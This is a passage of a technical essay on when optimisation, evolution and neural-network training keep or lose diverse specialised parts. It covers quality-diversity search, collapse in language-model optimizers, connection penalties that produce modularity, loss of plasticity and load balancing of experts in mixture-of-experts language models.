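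One of Foxabbott's examples, from work by Dang and colleagues, is a string of n digits, each 0 or 1, that scores best when every digit is 1. Strings close to all ones score very poorly, so the search stalls with k zeros left. Random changes must then flip exactly those k digits at once. With n = 100, k = 5 and each digit flipping 1% of the time, the chance per attempt is about one in 26 billion. But if the population contains two such strings with their zeros in entirely different places, a child that takes each digit from either parent at random has about a one in 1,000 chance of inheriting only ones. Two identical parents could never produce the all-ones string this way. Dang and colleagues proved that, for fixed k, the time needed grows like nᵏ with random changes alone, but only like n log n under several methods that keep the population diverse.

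Quality-diversity search preserves variety by dividing possible behaviours into a grid and keeping the best solution found in each cell. For a legged robot, the grid might be based on how often each foot touches the ground. A new solution can replace only the one in its own cell, so the best running gait can't displace the best hopping gait.

Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, tested whether keeping varied solutions also helps to find a single best behaviour. They used a network trained without rewards on recordings of varied movements. A list of 50 numbers determines how the network makes a simulated robot behave, so the search only has to adjust those numbers. One method looked for the list with the highest score, while the other kept an archive of varied lists in 2,500 cells. The archive method reached a higher maximum score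 on all the tasks they compared. They attribute this to the variety helping the search escape local optima.

This is stronger evidence than the usual measures of quality-diversity search, which add up the scores in all the filled cells and so reward variety by definition. However, the comparison was with one optimizer, not several independent ones, so it is unclear how much of the gain required an archive. An archive was also not enough by itself. On the hardest tasks, which involved walking through a maze or handling a cube, archive methods that changed a network's weights directly scored close to zero because random changes almost never produced a useful behaviour worth keeping.

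The result also doesn't show that a finished system will remain diverse, because diversity that helps a search may not last after the search ends. Once the search has found the best behaviour, a designer who needs only that one can delete the rest of the archive. In Foxabbott's most successful demonstration, the population started widely spread and gradually concentrated around the best solution.

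### Language-model optimizers that settle on one idea

Developers now use language models to run similar searches. The model proposes a solution, a program scores it, and the model uses the scores to propose better ones. In *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied such searches for new molecules, for useful monitoring points in a network, and for fast programs on graphics chips. Of the 161 runs they could assess, 55% had narrowed to a few design principles, had stopped improving with at least 30% of their budget left, and were still far from the best known solution. Another 23% showed weaker signs of the same problem.

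The searches often looked more varied than they were. To measure variety, Ran and colleagues used an effective count that gives little weight to rare types. If 49 of 50 molecules share one core structure and the last has another, the effective number of structures is about 1.1. In searches with four recent language models, the effective number among the best 50 molecules fell from around 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6. A standard measure of chemical diversity stayed moderate because the models kept making small changes around the same core. Similarly, the code of the chip programs often kept changing while the underlying method of calculation stayed the same.

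Another optimizer, PiEvo, keeps an explicit list of principles and revises it when results are surprising. Its best molecules had about 31 effective core structures, but in one run about 90% of the last thousand attempts followed a single strategy, building large rings of atoms. That run's results were poor but unsurprising, so PiEvo had little reason to revise its principles.

In the chip programs, a method usually received dozens of further attempts if its first version was faster than the current leader, but only a handful if it was slower, or none if it was far behind. The method that human experts use almost always started out slower. This is only a correlation, but it fits the pattern of module collapse.

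Narrowing did no harm when the search had already found a good solution. On a small network where Ran and colleagues could check every possibility, the searches typically came within 5% of the optimum, and none of the 25 runs counted as a collapse. On a simple chip program, all 25 runs with one optimizer beat the expert version, although nearly all settled on one or two methods. The convergence objection accurately describes these cases of successful optimization.

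Adding variety from outside helped only a little. The researchers tried making the model's output more random, adding web search and using two language models together, but 54% of the 65 molecule runs with such changes still met all three conditions for collapse. They also tried telling the model the principle behind the best known molecules without revealing the molecules. With this hint given 40% of the way through the search, DeepSeek V4 Flash's average best score rose from 3.998 to 4.699, equal to the best known. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 didn't. With the chip programs, a similar hint helped in 13 of 41 runs and made nine worse, because even a good method can take many attempts to implement well.

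## Why different tasks and changing environments favour specialised parts

The members of an ensemble all attempt the same problem, but most systems have several tasks to do. Whether a system should divide those tasks among its parts depends on how fast a part's output grows as it concentrates on one task.

Suppose two modules each have one unit of effort to spend on two tasks, and spending effort e on a task produces eᵃ. If each module specialises in a different task, their total output is 1 + 1 = 2, whatever the value of a. If each splits its effort equally between the tasks, their total output is 4 × 0.5ᵃ, which is 1 when a = 2 and about 2.83 when a = 0.5. Specialists therefore produce more than generalists when a is above 1, so that doubling the effort more than doubles the output (accelerating returns), and less when a is below 1 (diminishing returns).

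But accelerating returns don't guarantee that the specialists will differ. With a = 2, two modules that both work on the first task also produce a total of 2. The system benefits from different specialists only if it needs both tasks done. For example, if its score is the product of its totals on the two tasks, two different specialists score 1, two generalists score 0.25, and two specialists in the same task score 0.

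In the model of weight decay, a penalty that levelled off left only one circuit because all the circuits performed the same task. When the tasks differ, the same penalty can leave one specialised circuit for each.

The ecologist Richard Levins drew a similar distinction in the 1960s to predict when organisms facing two environments should specialise. Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, describe accelerating returns as the most studied of three reasons why group members divide their work. Kramer and Kümmerli (2021), in *Losing out to improve group fitness*, trace the idea to Adam Smith, but add that a group may divide its tasks even when specialising makes individuals perform worse.

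This can happen when the tasks depend on each other. Suppose one task is proposing answers, the other is checking them, and a module can't usefully check its own proposals. The score is then A₁B₂ + A₂B₁, where A is a module's output of proposals and B is its output of checks. With a = 0.75, returns diminish, and two generalists score about 0.71. If one module specialises in proposing and the other stays a generalist, the score falls to 0.59. If the other then specialises in checking, the score rises to 1. The objection's weighted average can't represent this case because it gives each strategy the same payoff whatever the other parts do.

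However, a specialist that learns only a few categories loses some protection against overfitting, or fitting accidental details of its training data. *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining* (2025) notes that training on many categories helps prevent overfitting.

### Goals that change in parts

A network can solve a task that has separate parts without having separate parts itself. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) reports that simulated evolution towards a constant goal usually produces non-modular networks. Even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that make it fitter but less modular, which is roughly what we would expect if the convergence objection were right.

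Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, found that modules evolve if the goal keeps changing and each new goal combines the same sub-problems differently. They called these modularly varying goals. In one example, a network views an eight-pixel "retina" on which certain patterns count as objects. For a while it must report whether there is an object on both the left and the right, and then whether there is one on either side. A network with a separate detector for each side can switch goals by rewiring only the step that combines their outputs, whereas one that processes both sides together may have to change throughout.

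In these simulations, networks evolved a module for each sub-problem and adapted quickly when the goal changed. Kashtan and Alon suggest that the changes guide evolution towards networks that are only a few steps from a good solution to every goal. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues found the same effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

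Changing goals don't always produce modules. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals produce modules if mutations multiply the strength of a connection by a random number, but not if they add a random number. Multiplication leaves a connection near zero once it gets there, while addition soon moves it away. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts and parasites with alternating targets and found that this didn't produce more modularity under any of the settings tried. Parter and colleagues linked variable habitats to more modular metabolism in bacteria, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* questions the link.

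Specialised parts may evolve without changing goals if a system has to do several things at once. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, simulated gene networks that had to acquire a new pattern of activity while keeping an old one. Modules evolved because they stopped the two patterns from interfering with each other. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that modularity increased more in networks with fewer connections. Training an AI model on many tasks together is closer to requiring several patterns at once than to changing goals over time.

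### A penalty that creates modules

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, produced modules without changing the goal. They evolved small networks on the retina problem, where the task was always to detect whether there was an object on both sides. In 50 runs, selection depended only on accuracy. In another 50, it also favoured networks with fewer and shorter connections, though this preference affected selection only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations, they compared the best network from each run. They also measured how long networks with perfect accuracy took to adapt when the goal changed.

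| Measure | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The modularity score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network with the same total number of connections. Clune and colleagues found perfectly accurate networks at many levels of modularity, so selecting for accuracy alone did not favour separating the two detectors. But the accurate networks with the least wiring were modular. The researchers suggest that the wiring penalty also raised accuracy by leaving evolution fewer connections to adjust.

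This result counts against the objection's third premise, because it shows that pressure for efficiency can create separate parts instead of removing them. The premise assumes a penalty for each part the system keeps, but here the penalty was on connections, and separate parts need fewer of them. If every node in a group of N connects to every other, the group has about N² connections. Splitting it into m equal groups with no links between them leaves about N²/m, so dividing 200 nodes into two halves cuts the connections from about 40,000 to about 20,000.

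These parts differ in function. The experiment gives no evidence that the penalty would preserve two rival detectors for the left side, and the penalty would probably remove one. Some of the modularity also had little to do with the task. When Clune and colleagues used a problem that required information from all eight pixels together, the penalty still made networks more modular, though less so than on the original problem.

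A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that a connection penalty also produces hierarchies of modules, which did not evolve without it even when the task was hierarchical. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (Dehghani, 2026) suggests that modularity doesn't simply rise as networks improve. The study selected networks only for predicting a chaotic pattern. The cost of their connections fell, while their modularity settled into a narrow middle range. But evolution could change only five general settings, such as size and connections per node, so it could not produce a module suited to a particular job.

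### Separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate jobs

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how far a designer must separate two parts of a network before they do different work. Their network had two densely connected halves of 100 neurons each, and each half received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could therefore specialise in recognising its own digit and send the other half only whether that digit was odd or even.

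The researchers measured specialisation in three ways. First, they forced the output of each half of the network through five neurons, then retrained only the final weights to see which digit that half could identify. Second, they searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best identified each digit, and checked which half contained them. Third, they measured how similar a half's activity remained when its own digit stayed the same and the other digit changed.

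All three measures of specialisation rose as Béna and Goodman removed connections between the two halves of the network. Two of them barely rose until fewer than 1% of the possible connections remained (100 out of 10,000 in each direction). The third, based on weights, rose earlier, but not by much until about 11% remained. With more connections than that, the halves shared the work, even though a diagram of the network would have shown two distinct groups.

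In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) extended the work to several variations of this design. Specialisation emerged only when the environment had features that the network could usefully separate, and mostly when resources were very limited. How much each module specialised also changed over time, depending on when information passed between the modules and how much could pass.

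Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, found a less drastic way to produce specialists. They divided a layer of an image classifier into four modules and let only the most active one process each image. They also added two terms to the loss, one that favours a clear choice of module for each image and one that prevents module collapse by favouring equal use of the modules across many images.

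The network with competing modules classified photographs into 100 categories with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. Mutual information measures specialisation here, as how much knowing which module processed an image tells you about its category. It was 0.65 with competition, out of a possible 1.39, and 0.04 in the ordinary network. An earlier method that groups the weights into modules without making them compete reached 0.05. Some of the competing modules came to handle broad groups such as dogs or vehicles, although the routing terms never used the category labels.

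Mutual information may exaggerate how separate the modules were. Switching one off reduced accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on the categories it usually handled and by 11.4 points on the rest. That 11.0-point difference was hardly larger than the 10.6 points Rossigneux and Haroun found when they divided the same layer of the ordinary network. In the next layer, however, the difference was 18.2 points for the modular network and 6.8 for the ordinary one.

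They also trained a version in which all the modules stayed active. These modules still became associated with different categories, but accuracy fell sharply when only one could process each image. The modules had specialised but still depended on one another, like the jointly trained ensemble members that relied on one another's offsets.

### One module for each need

Parts can also specialise in different goals. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an animal with four needs, such as food and water. It lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Its internal level of each resource fell a little at every step, and it had to keep all four levels near a target of 5. It could see only its own levels and the squares around it, and it had a single life of 30,000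 steps to learn.

One version of the animal had a single network, trained on a reward that combined all four needs. The other had four smaller networks with the same total number of weights, and each was rewarded for only one need. Each of the four estimated how good every possible move was for its own need. The animal added up the four estimates for each move and usually made the move with the highest total.

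The single network did best after a long initial period of mostly random moves, but the four networks did at least as well with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that one module's pursuit of its own goal makes the others explore. While the animal is looking for water, the food module receives input from places it would never have steered the animal towards. The modular animal also reached stable levels sooner.

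From the halfway point on, the researchers held one internal level at 20. The modular animal kept its other three levels steady, but the single-network animal's levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

The reward formula may account for part of this difference. The combined reward is the reduction in √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴), where each d is a need's distance from its target. If the other needs are on target, moving one from a distance of 2 to 1 gives a reward of √16 − √1 = 3. Once the fourth need is stuck at a distance of 15, the same improvement gives only about 0.03. A module rewarded only for the need that improved would still get 3. So the single network may have done worse because one need stuck far from its target shrank the reward for improving the others. If so, a designer could fix the problem with a different formula.

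A larger study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), found similar benefits in various environments and showed that modular agents coped better as the number of needs grew. It attributes these results to the agents' exploration and more efficient representations.

These modules qualify as sub-agents, and keeping their goals separate helped the whole animal learn. But the researchers built them in, so the experiments don't show that training would create them. The modules also had no veto power and did not negotiate, because adding up their estimates settled every conflict.

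In other experiments, the parts share a goal but contribute different information or abilities. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* reports that modular agents handled unfamiliar navigation tasks better than agents with one undivided network, even when the undivided agents had trained ten times as long. *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation* describes an agent with two maps, one centred on itself and the other fixed to its surroundings. The goal and obstacles moved every 1,000 episodes. The agent relearned good routes quickly after each move, while a version without the self-centred map took much longer. This seems reasonable, since knowing how to get around an obstacle remains useful when the obstacle moves.

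In *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines*, Hein and Bongard (2026) evolved 100 simulated machines made of springs, each with its own shape and way of moving, then trained springy connectors to join them in pairs. On their own, the machines travelled almost four body lengths on flat ground but averaged only slightly more than two in twelve new environments such as ice, sand and wind. Without further training, pairs of different machines with loose connectors did best in the new environments.

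The connectors changed the movement of the weaker machine more than that of the stronger one. If varied pairs did better only because they were more likely to contain a machine suited to the new ground, the connectors should have learned to interfere as little as possible. Tight connectors did poorly, so the benefit depended on how the machines were joined as well as on how different they were.

### How sub-agents might arise without a designer

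One alignment researcher has suggested several ways that evolution or training could produce sub-agents nobody designed. The researcher presents these as rough conjectures and proposes experiments for some of them.

In the most detailed example, an animal meets a predator and must either fight or flee. The right choice depends on the predator's strength and speed, which the animal doesn't yet know. Suppose that it learns these after three seconds, that planning either response takes three seconds, and that it must act within four. If it waits for this information before planning, it will be ready after six seconds, which is too late. If separate parts of its brain work on both plans at once, it can act after three seconds.

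Selection would favour this arrangement only if the two plans share little computation and each requires real planning. To test the idea, a researcher could give a network most of the information for a decision at the start and reveal the deciding fact only at its last layer. If the idea is right, several complete plans might form in the earlier layers. However, fighting and fleeing both serve survival, so the example is a good reason to expect a system under time pressure to keep rival strategies, but a weaker reason to expect rival goals.

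Training may also find several small circuits more easily than one large one. A small circuit constrains fewer of a network's weights, so more of the possible networks contain it. If a complicated goal breaks down into simpler ones, training might therefore produce a circuit for each and a mechanism to switch between them.

A related suggestion is that Kashtan and Alon's result about modules also applies to sub-agents. If an animal always needs food but meets predators only now and then, separate systems for eating and hiding may be easier to evolve than one system that does both. A harmful mutation in one system would also leave the other intact. The simulations support the claim about modules, but they don't test the claim about sub-agents, because the networks they used recognised patterns and had no preferences.

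The researcher also suggests that a mind might acquire sub-agents by modelling other agents. Someone who often has to predict how a group will settle a dispute may learn to simulate its members, and the simulations might then influence the person's own decisions. Simulation alone is not enough for this, because a person can predict what a rival wants without starting to want it.

The last suggestion is that opposed parts may find each other's mistakes. Adversarial networks and actor-critic systems show that such designs can work, but engineers chose those designs, so they are not evidence that training alone would produce opposed parts.

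A commenter proposed a simple problem for testing when a network divides its work. The network receives two equally large groups of numbers and must find the median of them all. If every number in the first group is smaller than every number in the second, the median is halfway between the largest number in the first and the smallest in the second. Two modules can find those numbers separately. As the groups overlap more, the network must compare more numbers across them, and the division becomes less useful. An experimenter could increase the overlap gradually and see when the modules disappear.

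### What collapse costs when conditions change

A system that has lost its variety may perform well until it has to learn something new. Loss of plasticity is a trained network's reduced ability to learn compared with a fresh network of the same design. It differs from forgetting because the network may still perform its old tasks well. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Dohare and colleagues in which standard networks trained on long sequences of tasks eventually did no better than linear networks. Dohare and colleagues argue that training relies on the variety in a network's random starting weights and uses it up without replacing it.

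Joudaki and colleagues identify two traps, frozen units and cloned units. A frozen unit's output no longer responds to small changes in its input, so the gradient on its incoming weights is zero and those weights stop changing. Cloned units always give identical outputs.

Clones stay alike because they receive identical gradients. Suppose two units contribute v₁f(w₁x) + v₂f(w₂x) to a network's output, where x is the input and f is the function each unit applies. The gradient on w₁ is proportional to v₁f′(w₁x)x, and the gradient on v₁ is proportional to f(w₁x). The second unit's gradients have the same form, with w₂ and v₂ in place of w₁ and v₁. If both units have the same weights, their gradients match on any data, so every step changes them identically and the network can use them only as a single unit.

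Joudaki and colleagues argue that ordinary training moves networks towards these traps. Training first makes a network's features more varied, then compresses them to those most relevant to the task. Compression often helps the network handle new examples of the same task, but it leaves fewer features for learning a different one. The convergence objection may therefore be correct about training on fixed data, even when that training produces a system that is worse later.

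Whether an unused module is worth keeping depends on how often the system will need it. Suppose that keeping it lowers performance by c per step, and that without it, performance is lower by g per step for the R steps the system takes to relearn the task. If the task returns every T steps, the module is worth keeping when cT < gR. With g = 0.1, R = 60 and T = 1,000, c must be below 0.006. Ordinary training doesn't make this comparison, because the loss measures performance only on the current data. Changing goals can preserve modules only if the changes happen during training and often enough. Clune and colleagues found that when the goal changed slowly, modularly varying goals produced less modularity than a connection penalty did.

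Designers can deliberately restore some variety. To test this, Joudaki and colleagues copied the units of a trained network to make a larger one, then continued training it. With ordinary gradient descent, the copies stayed identical. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, made them diverge, and so did adding noise to the gradients. In simple networks, the copies began to diverge after a single step with noise 1% as large as the gradient. In vision transformers, which are more complex, a small disturbance also made the copies diverge, but they didn't become very different.

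## Do mixture-of-experts models starve their weaker experts?

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, so module collapse is a practical problem for the companies that train them. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers, h. At a mixture-of-experts layer, the router gives every expert i a score sᵢ = wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is a list of learned weights for that expert. It picks the k experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into weights gᵢ with softmax, and adds up the weighted outputs:

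output = sum of gᵢEᵢ(h) over the k chosen experts

OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight of them for each token. Developers can therefore add experts without adding much computation per token. But Li (2026) points out in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that experts the router doesn't pick for a token get no gradient from it, so they learn nothing from it. Rarely picked experts may go untrained for a long time, while often picked ones may receive more tokens than they have room for.

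### How a small lead grows

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, prove that in a simple model with two experts, any head start leads to complete collapse. Let p₁ and p₂ be the experts' shares of the inputs and κ₁ and κ₂ their levels of skill. An expert's loss falls in proportion to its skill, and its skill grows in proportion to its share. The shares follow replicator dynamics, so the expert with the lower loss gains share. With all the rates set to 1, this gives

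d(κ₁ − κ₂)/dt = p₁ − p₂

d log(p₁/p₂)/dt = κ₁ − κ₂

Suppose expert 1 starts with more than half the inputs and is at least as skilled as expert 2. The first equation implies that its lead in skill grows, and the second implies that its share grows too, so its share never falls back to one half. The lead in skill therefore always grows at least as fast as its initial rate, c = p₁(0) − p₂(0), so log(p₁/p₂) rises by at least ct²/2. This bound grows without limit, so p₁ approaches 1.

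When strategies have fixed payoffs, the same logarithm grows only in proportion to t. Here it grows faster, because the leading expert gets more practice and its advantage keeps increasing. If two equally skilled experts start with 51% and 49% of the inputs, the first reaches 99% at about t = 8. If it starts with 50.1%, a head start ten times smaller, it gets there only a little later, at about t = 11.

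Li and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a description of real training. In it, all the inputs are alike, so the losing expert has no kind of input to specialize in. Skill also grows without limit, so the pressure on the router never fades.

### Slow recovery and lasting collapse

In the model that Xu and colleagues study, the pressure fades as the experts approach their shared target. The remaining error shrinks exponentially, so the router's scores can move only a finite total distance, which keeps every expert's share above zero.

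But the guaranteed minimum share can be tiny. If an expert starts with one eighth of the routing and the proof limits the total movement of the scores to 5, the guaranteed minimum is about 0.0006%. When the experts learn slowly compared with the router, the limit on movement is larger, so the guaranteed minimum is smaller.

An expert with a tiny share also recovers slowly. Its score barely moves under ordinary gradient descent, and a given change in score then has less effect on a small share than on a large one. With two experts, the neglected one's share p grows at the rate

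dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ

where Δ is its current advantage over the other expert. For the same advantage, a share of 0.1% grows about 60,000 times more slowly than a share of 50%. This is where the recovery time proportional to 1/p comes from.

With more than two experts, a neglected expert can recover faster. If the most heavily used of the other experts also perform worst, the router soon lowers their scores. The neglected expert's share then rises even though its own score has barely changed, and the recovery time grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

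Xu and colleagues tested how long a weakened expert takes to recover in a small language model with eight experts per layer, two of them active for each token, and no load balancing. They lowered one expert's average share to between 0.5% and 4% and waited for it to return to 5%. Recovery took an average of 796 training steps, counting cases that hadn't recovered after 1,024 steps as 1,024.

In a second version, they removed the difference between the router's training signals for the neglected expert and for the busiest other expert, but only on the type of news article that the router was most likely to send to the neglected expert. Recovery then took 44 steps longer on average, and the share of cases that recovered fell by 8.6 percentage points. So the neglected expert recovered partly because some inputs suited it, which the two-expert proof rules out.

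Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, describes a collapse that doesn't heal with time. Each time the router picks an expert, that expert's score rises by an amount proportional to a, and all scores decay towards zero at rate γ. If y is the difference between two experts' scores, then

dy/dt = a tanh(y/2T) − γy

The term tanh(y/2T) is the difference between the two experts' shares of the inputs, and a higher temperature T makes routing more even. The experts always return to equal shares if a is below 2γT. Above that threshold, equal shares are unstable, and the system settles into one of two lopsided states. With γ = T = 1 and a = 4, the favoured expert gets about 98% of the inputs.

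More training doesn't help, because the lopsided state is stable. A constant push towards the other expert has a lasting effect only if it exceeds a threshold, about 1.07 in this example. Above the threshold, the router switches to the other expert and stays there after the push ends.

Whether the other experts recover slowly or collapse for good therefore depends on what keeps the leading expert ahead. If its lead depends on an error that training is removing, the others keep some share and may recover, and a longer run or a different optimizer may be enough. But if each use of an expert makes its next use more likely, regardless of how well the whole system is doing, the others won't recover unless someone changes the training objective or the routing rule.

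Real models probably fall in between, but picking only the top k experts makes lasting collapse more likely. In Xu and colleagues' theory, every expert contributes a little to every output, so it always learns a little. In a top-k model, an expert that is never picked gets no training signal from the task.

Kiselev also trained a small network on data that followed two different lines. The router had to pick one of two experts for each input, and each expert could fit only a straight line. With a built-in bias towards one expert and no balancing, the router sent nearly all the inputs to that expert. A strong enough balancing penalty divided the inputs more equally and also reduced the error, so the discarded expert would have been useful.

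### What it costs to keep every expert busy

Developers don't usually wait to see whether neglected experts recover. According to Mouzouni (2026), in *Congestion or Temperature?*, every production mixture-of-experts model has some mechanism for balancing the load. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, give the standard load-balancing loss as

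αN(h₁P₁ + h₂P₂ + … + h_NP_N)

Here N is the number of experts, hᵢ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability it gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one. The loss is α if each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and of the probability, and 4α if one expert gets all the tokens and all the probability. Small changes to the router's weights usually leave the token counts unchanged, so the gradient acts through the probabilities, and it pushes down hardest on the busiest expert's probability.

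The loss also reduces wasted computing time. Experts often run on different processors, and if one expert receives far more tokens than the rest, the other processors have to wait for it. Since the developer has already paid for the memory that holds all the experts, and using them unequally wastes computing time, pressure for efficiency keeps the weaker experts in use. This is partly the reverse of the convergence objection's third premise.

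But balancing can make the model worse at its task. Molodtsov and colleagues note that the gradient of the balancing loss may conflict with the gradient of the task loss, which can slow training or limit the model's final quality. Gan and Lei (2025) argue in *Mixture-of-Experts with Gradient Conflict-Driven Subspace Topology Pruning for Emergent Modularity* that forced balancing sends unrelated tokens to the same expert, where their gradients interfere. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) reports an experiment with 16 experts in which a penalty for unequal use could make training succeed less often, even when the process that generated the data used all of its components equally.

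The size of the batch matters too. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove for a simplified case that the balancing loss makes a router ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common. Tokens in a large, varied batch may share little that is informative. But if a small batch is mostly chemistry, the router learns to ignore that the text is about chemistry, and it may learn to ignore law from the next batch. They suggest that this is why earlier researchers found that models balanced over small batches lost their specialisation.

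The main alternative, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, adds a bias bᵢ to each expert's score before the router picks the top k. After each batch, the training program raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones. This method adds nothing to the loss, so no second gradient conflicts with the first. Suppose two experts score 2.0 and 1.9 for one token, and 3.0 and 1.0 for another. Lowering the first expert's bias by 0.2 moves the first token to the second expert but leaves the other token with the first expert. The method therefore mostly moves tokens for which the experts' scores were close.

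Balancing with biases still sends some tokens to an expert with a lower score, and it adjusts the biases according to how many tokens the experts receive, not how well they perform. It also works better with large batches, according to work that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite. They compared gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, with Trinity-Mini, which uses biases. In gpt-oss-20b, the representations of different tokens became more alike in deeper layers, and training had made the router insensitive to the part they shared. They found no such pattern in Trinity-Mini, but it also had a different optimizer and its representations didn't become more alike, so the comparison can't show that the balancing method made the difference.

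Mouzouni measured how evenly OLMoE used its experts at 14 points in training, from step 5,000 to the released model, by running the same 50 short texts through each version. The balance hardly changed. In an average layer, the busiest expert received between 4.0 and 4.4 times an equal share. By an entropy-based measure, the load was about as even as if the model had used only 43 to 46 of its 64 experts, all equally. This widely used open model therefore used its experts unevenly but did not collapse onto a few of them, although the measurements don't show what would have happened without balancing.

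The first version of Mouzouni's paper, from April 2026, reported three phases in which the pressure towards balance rose and then relaxed. Mouzouni withdrew this claim in November. Adding the same number to every expert's score changed the original method's results, even though it has no effect on routing. Kiselev's paper still cites the earlier claim.

### Equal use without specialisation

A router that picked experts at random would balance the load perfectly, but nothing in the routing would make the experts differ. Li and colleagues tested how closely balance and specialisation go together in practice. They took two pretrained language models, DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B, kept the original weights fixed, and added eight small experts, with four active for each token. They then trained the experts on five mixtures of tasks, each with five to eight text-classification tasks.

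To measure specialisation, they calculated each expert's purity, the share of its training signal that came from its main task. An expert that learned equally from five tasks would have a purity of 0.2. They counted an expert as in regular use if it received at least half of an equal share. The table shows averages over both models and all five mixtures.

| Training method | Accuracy | Variance of load | Experts in regular use | Purity |
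|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 75.9% | 0.031 | 52% | 0.44 |
| Load-balancing loss, per update | 75.6% | 0.010 | 73% | 0.44 |
| Load-balancing loss, per small batch | 75.7% | 0.008 | 75% | 0.44 |
| Penalty for conflicting gradients | 74.4% | 0.001 | 97% | 0.42 |
| Gradient-aligned routing | 77.0% | 0.015 | 62% | 0.56 |

The two balancing losses reduced load variance by at least two thirds, but purity stayed almost the same and accuracy fell slightly. The method with the most even load was the least accurate of these five. Gradient-aligned routing, which Li and colleagues propose, left the load less even than the balancing losses did but raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points over the task loss alone.

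Their method rewards the router for sending examples to the same expert when those examples would change its weights in similar directions. For each expert, it adds up the gradients of the examples sent there, squares the length of the total, and divides by the number of examples. The total is longer when the gradients are similar, because conflicting gradients partly cancel. Suppose three examples have gradients of length 1, the first two have a dot product of 0.9, and the third has a dot product of 0.2 with each of them. Sending the first two to one expert and the third to another gives (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 + 1 = 2.9, while either of the other pairings gives 2.2.

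If it were not divided by the number of examples, the squared length would grow faster than the load and reward the router for sending more examples to an expert that was already busy. In a shorter experiment with a third model, RoBERTa, accuracy was 79.0% without the reward, 79.4% with the reward but no division, and 79.9% with the full reward.

Each gradient came from a group of up to eight examples of the same task, which probably made the tasks easier to separate than they would be in ordinary text, which has no task labels. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning existing models for classification, so the gain may not carry over to training a large model from scratch.

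One result from the same paper is more favourable to the convergence objection. When the router could pick only one expert per example and the whole network continued to learn, training on the task loss alone ended with a single dominant expert in 17 of 25 runs, compared with one of 25 with gradient-aligned routing. Yet average accuracy was similar, at 80.4% and 81.5% respectively. Collapse seems to have lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, probably because the network the experts shared could perform most of the task.

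Molodtsov and colleagues point out that balancing can even hide a loss of diversity. Developers often divide experts into groups, one for each processor, and make the router use the same number of experts from each group. The groups then learn from similar mixtures of tokens and may end up doing the same things. To even out the groups, their method penalises concentration among the chosen experts. It also rewards the router for choosing experts decisively for each token. Compared with OLMoE-7B, the method improved balance by 40% and reduced perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by 5.6%.

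Another approach is to reward the router for treating different inputs differently. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ECo-MoE*, evolved the bodies of simulated robots while a shared controller learned to move them. The controller had four experts, and a router weighted their outputs according to each robot's genetic code. The researchers added a term to the loss that favoured different weights for robots with very different codes. Several experts stayed in use throughout evolution with this term, but the routing quickly collapsed to one expert without it.

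The mixture did better than a single controller slightly larger than the whole mixture when the robots had to stay upright or cross ground with potholes. On flat ground there was no significant difference. There, evolution had filled the population with similar snake-like bodies, so the experts had little to specialise in. In a version with eight experts, the router gave several of them almost no weight throughout. Keeping more experts in use would therefore not necessarily have helped, which fits the earlier conclusion that specialists are worth having when the tasks differ.

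### The experts that work on everything

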